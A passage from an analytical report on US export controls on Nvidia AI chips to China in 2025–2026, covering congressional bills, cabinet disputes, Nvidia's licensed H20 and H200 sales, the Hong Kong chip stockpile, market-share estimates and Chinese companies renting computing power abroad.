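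### Did American controls cause China's push?

Opponents of the sales say Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does. China was trying to build up its own chip industry before the American controls of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in chipmakers, and in 2015 it made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan.

For AI chips, though, these programmes had little effect at first. Croucher cites Huang's claim in May 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia for years while their government subsidised alternatives. The controls then gave them their own reason to find another supplier. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, an expert in CFR's discussion, argued that Washington had pushed China to become self-reliant faster by imposing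 restrictions and then relaxing them. ITIF wrote that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted".

Both accounts can be right. The Chinese government wanted domestic chips early on, and Chinese companies came to want them later, partly because of American policy. But a decision about sales depends on whether they would slow the push for domestic chips now. The record since July 2025 suggests they would not, because Beijing restricted the H20 and then the H200 soon after Washington offered each one. Perhaps a steadier American policy would have reassured Chinese buyers, but that has hardly been tested, because Washington kept reversing itself on the H20.

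McGuire, by contrast, considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The only other explanation he saw was that Beijing didn't understand how severe its shortage was. If it was a tactic, the policy may not be fixed, because a government that is bluffing will accept the right offer. But even when offered the much better H200, Beijing let in only small numbers. Officials may well understand the shortage and accept part of it to build a domestic industry. In that case their goal is fixed, but how fast they pursue it depends on how badly Chinese developers need chips.

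### Congress and the GAIN AI Act

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected within days of the H20 decision. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July 2025, he argued that the H20 far surpassed what China could make itself and would substantially advance Chinese AI. In a separate letter that month, the committee's Democrats asked why the administration was removing controls it had imposed on national security grounds only three months earlier (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They also challenged a claim by Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. Even if Bessent was right, that left open how many of these chips Huawei could make.

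The GAIN AI Act, whose main Senate sponsors were Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, took a less direct approach. Before exporting advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that American buyers had the first chance to buy them, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it wasn't offering the foreign customer better terms.

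The priority rule would have limited China's supply only while chips were scarce, since it would not have blocked exports once Nvidia had met American demand. The bill therefore dealt mainly with IFP's concern about competition for factory capacity, and only indirectly with China's total computing power.

The Senate passed the measure as part of its annual defence bill in October 2025, by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Congressional negotiators left it out of the final version in December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. The next month BIS put a similar certification into its H200 rule, but the administration can change that rule without asking Congress.

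Lawmakers tried again with the defence bill for 2027. In July 2026, Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That month, Beijing objected to plans to add the act and two other bills to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By 13 November, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

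Faisal describes the three bills as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so that it can detect smuggling.
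- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add them to the defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the final bill.

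The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing ban on Blackwell sales into law, but it would not ban the H200. To stop H200 sales, Congress would have to block individual licences within the 30-day review period. Withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little if China could make enough good chips itself, so the MATCH Act, which would help keep Chinese production low, may matter more to the argument for withholding.

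### Bessent and Lutnick

The argument also reached the cabinet. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) listed Lutnick among the officials leading AI policy as Sacks stepped back from daily involvement. By November Bessent was openly criticising Lutnick's department over Megaspeed, the company in the smuggling investigation.

Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The list names companies that American exporters can't supply without a licence. Commerce leads the interagency committee that decides on additions. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found that Commerce had not added any companies to the list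 in more than a year. Megaspeed says it complies with American export law.

Croucher presented the dispute as one between Bessent, who wanted to deny China advanced technology, and Lutnick, who wanted to make China dependent on it. Bessent's earlier statements don't fit that division. In August 2025 he defended the H20 sales, saying "there are no national security concerns here", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Like Sacks, he also argued that the world must not adopt Chinese technology as its standard, and he warned of a Huawei "digital Belt and Road", according to Fortune (2025). Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* reported that he suggested even Blackwells might be sold to China in 12 to 24 months, once Nvidia had better chips.

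In the November interview, Bessent said that Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". He probably meant chips newer than the Hopper generation, not the H200, even though the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. A week later he said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. The two secretaries did not publicly disagree about licensed H200 sales, which Moolenaar's allies in Congress and the think tanks most wanted to stop.

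## What the sales record of 2025 and 2026 shows

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China expected Chinese companies to buy them and Huawei to lose business. Opponents expected Beijing to limit the purchases and Huawei to sell everything it made anyway. Nvidia's sales since early 2025 are an imperfect test of both predictions, because Washington and Beijing never allowed free trade in the chips at the same time.

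### Nvidia's licensed sales

Nvidia made the H20 for China, so its H20 revenue shows roughly how much Chinese companies bought before Washington required a licence on 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 revenue for the quarter to 27 April. Some customers may have ordered early because they feared a ban, so normal demand may have been lower.

| Period | Sales to China of the H20 or licensed Hopper chips | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
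|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | about 12% |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | about 0.1% |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | less than $890 million | less than 1% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | about 2% |

H20 sales never recovered from the ban. In late August 2025, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped any chips under them. (Nvidia's financial year 2026 began in January 2025.) Three months later, on the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

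If Beijing's pressure stopped the orders, Chinese companies may still have preferred the H20. But if they had instead found Chinese chips that served them equally well, the H20 was no longer "one step ahead", and Lutnick's plan would have failed even without Beijing's interference. Fortune had written in August that Chinese chipmakers might soon offer better products than Washington allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

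Washington caused some of the delay in selling the H200. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the State Department held up licences in early February 2026 while it pushed for tighter terms. Kress said around then that the government had approved small amounts, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*). Reuters reported that by May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

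Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). They brought in less than 1% of that quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Croucher cites a stock-market filing in which Nvidia told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases Washington had approved. The filing is stronger evidence of Beijing's role than press reports that cite unnamed officials, because a company can face legal action for misleading its investors.

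Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, about half the H20 revenue of early 2025. But on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

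Nvidia had several possible reasons to stop. Many H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong. The company had said in August, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), that Hopper shipments reduced its profit margin and that it could not make enough chips to meet worldwide demand. The announcement also came a day after BIS released its rule on overseas data centres and less than a week after Huang resigned over the scandal. The halt is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing or Chinese companies wanted.

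Nvidia grew quickly without much Chinese business. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Chinese revenue made up 2% of data-centre sales, so it can't have paid for much of the research on Nvidia's next chips, which ITIF had argued it helps fund.

### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which suggests tens of thousands had reached the mainland with permission. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

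Beijing had earlier seemed willing to let in more chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory wrote that Beijing had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in early 2026, although the companies had not yet placed orders. By July, the expected total for all companies was less than 200,000. These figures may describe different approval schemes, but the number of chips that arrived was far below both.

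The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China from late April to late October. For 600,000 chips, that would be less than $5,500 each. Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics card lists for more than $11,000, so the H200 must cost far more than $5,500. Nvidia therefore can't have recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owned the chips, or Reuters' sources overstated the number.

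If the number is right, the stockpile is about two-thirds of the roughly 890,000 chips that the American cap allowed. That would mean Beijing was the main obstacle by the autumn, since the chips had left the United States and were waiting at the border.

### Demand from Chinese companies

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Memory shortages were making servers more expensive everywhere, but TNW reported that Nvidia planned to raise prices by a little over 15%, so most of the rise in China probably came from scarcity there.

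These prices make it unlikely that Washington's 25% charge explains the low sales. A company that would pay three times last year's price for a server would hardly turn down a licensed chip because it cost 25% more. The other American conditions, such as laboratory tests and the screening of remote users, can't explain why 600,000 chips were stuck after leaving the United States, though they may have put off some buyers.

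Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with American export rules. At list prices the orders were worth over $35 billion, more than ten times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the previous two quarters. This is the best evidence in the record for Sacks's claim that Chinese developers would rather stay with Nvidia, but Beijing could still block the deliveries, as it blocked the H200s.

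Smuggling makes demand harder to measure. Nvidia's figures for China leave out chips smuggled in from other countries, so they understate how much computing power China has and how many of its developers still use CUDA. Smuggled chips may also have reduced the demand for licensed ones.

### Nvidia's share of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's market share seem to conflict, mainly because they cover different periods. The earlier figures come from Huang. For 2025, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate from the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports a lower one from the brokerage Bernstein.

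| Estimate by | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the American controls | about 95% | not given |
| Huang | May 2025 | about 50% | not given |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |

Hutong's and Bernstein's estimates may differ because they cover different products, or because one measures revenue and the other counts chips. Nvidia's chips generally cost more than Huawei's, so Nvidia's share of revenue would be higher than its share of chips sold. Huang's figure of 50% lies between the two estimates, so Nvidia probably had about half the market in 2025.

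Nvidia thus lost about the first 45 percentage points of market share while Washington was tightening its controls, which fits Huang's complaint that the controls helped Chinese competitors. But most of the further fall to Bernstein's 8% would have come after July 2025, when Washington began allowing sales again and Beijing restricted purchases, so lifting American controls did not win the market back.

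Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market also understates how much Chinese developers depend on the company. Data centres keep using Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years, and the market figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Chinese supply

Chinese chipmakers could not meet the demand that Beijing directed to them. SMIC was operating at 98% of its capacity in November 2026, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank quoted by Kok and colleagues. Ho said that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. These waits are more direct evidence of a shortage of AI chips than SMIC's overall use of capacity, because SMIC also makes chips for many other products.

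Nvidia's sales to China probably took almost no sales from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei had other buyers waiting. Beijing was also considering a rule that would require buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Imports would then guarantee additional orders for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

Sources disagree about how good the Chinese chips are. Industry analysts told the Associated Press in June that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was, by some measures, roughly comparable to the H200 (ABC News). Reuters wrote in November that the H200 had capabilities Chinese chips had yet to match, especially for training models with Nvidia's software. Both can be true, because a chip with similar specifications may still be harder to use for training. The high price of H200 servers suggests that buyers see a real difference, although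 long waits for Huawei's chips would also raise the price of any alternative available immediately.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies made up for some of the shortage by renting from overseas data centres, which supplied roughly 30% of their AI computing power, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research. Before the November rule, IFP projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later (Kok and colleagues).

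The H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or 60% of the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were projected to be renting at the end of 2026. If that 1 million is 30% of their total computing power, the total is about 3.3 million, and the H200s would have added nearly a fifth. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations and assumes that companies would have kept renting as many chips abroad if they could have installed H200s at home.

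Beijing therefore gave up a large amount of computing power to protect its chip industry. But limiting imports did less harm because China's AI companies could still rent good chips.

The November rule threatens that arrangement. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to advanced computing could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

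These early reactions are about expected delays, and nobody can yet measure the effect on Chinese models. Ho expected the rule to hurt start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax most, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals that had invested early in data centres in China.

The reactions suggest that restricting computing power can slow Chinese AI, as opponents of the sales argue. They also show that Chinese companies depended on American technology, which gave Washington the leverage that supporters wanted. But much of that leverage came from renting, because Washington can cut off access to a rented chip but not to an H200 already in a Chinese data centre. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the rule would probably also make domestic chips a priority for Chinese companies that had treated them as a back-up.

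### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supporters: Chinese companies will buy second-tier Nvidia chips if Washington allows it | Many wanted the H200, but Beijing admitted only tens of thousands |
| Supporters: the sales will take business from Huawei | No sign of this; buyers were waiting more than a year for Chinese chips |
| Supporters: Chinese developers will stay on CUDA | Partly; large companies kept ordering and renting Nvidia chips |
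| Opponents: Beijing will favour Chinese chips whatever Washington offers | Correct for the H20 and H200, with limited exceptions |
| Opponents: Chinese chipmakers will sell all they can make | Apparently correct in 2026 |
| Opponents: H200 sales will greatly increase China's computing power | Untested, because most of the chips did not reach the mainland |

Huawei could hardly lose business to Nvidia chips that were sitting in Hong Kong, as supporters of the sales can fairly object. But the queue for Chinese chips suggests that Huawei would have lost few sales in 2026 even if Beijing had let all the Nvidia chips in. Any effect on Huawei's research or software would take longer to appear than the 16 months between the H20 decision and Nvidia's halt.

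The prediction that Beijing would favour Chinese chips "whatever Washington offers" has also had only a limited test. Washington offered two second-tier chips, each after a ban and each with a charge attached. It never offered Blackwells or unconditional sales, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to refuse them.
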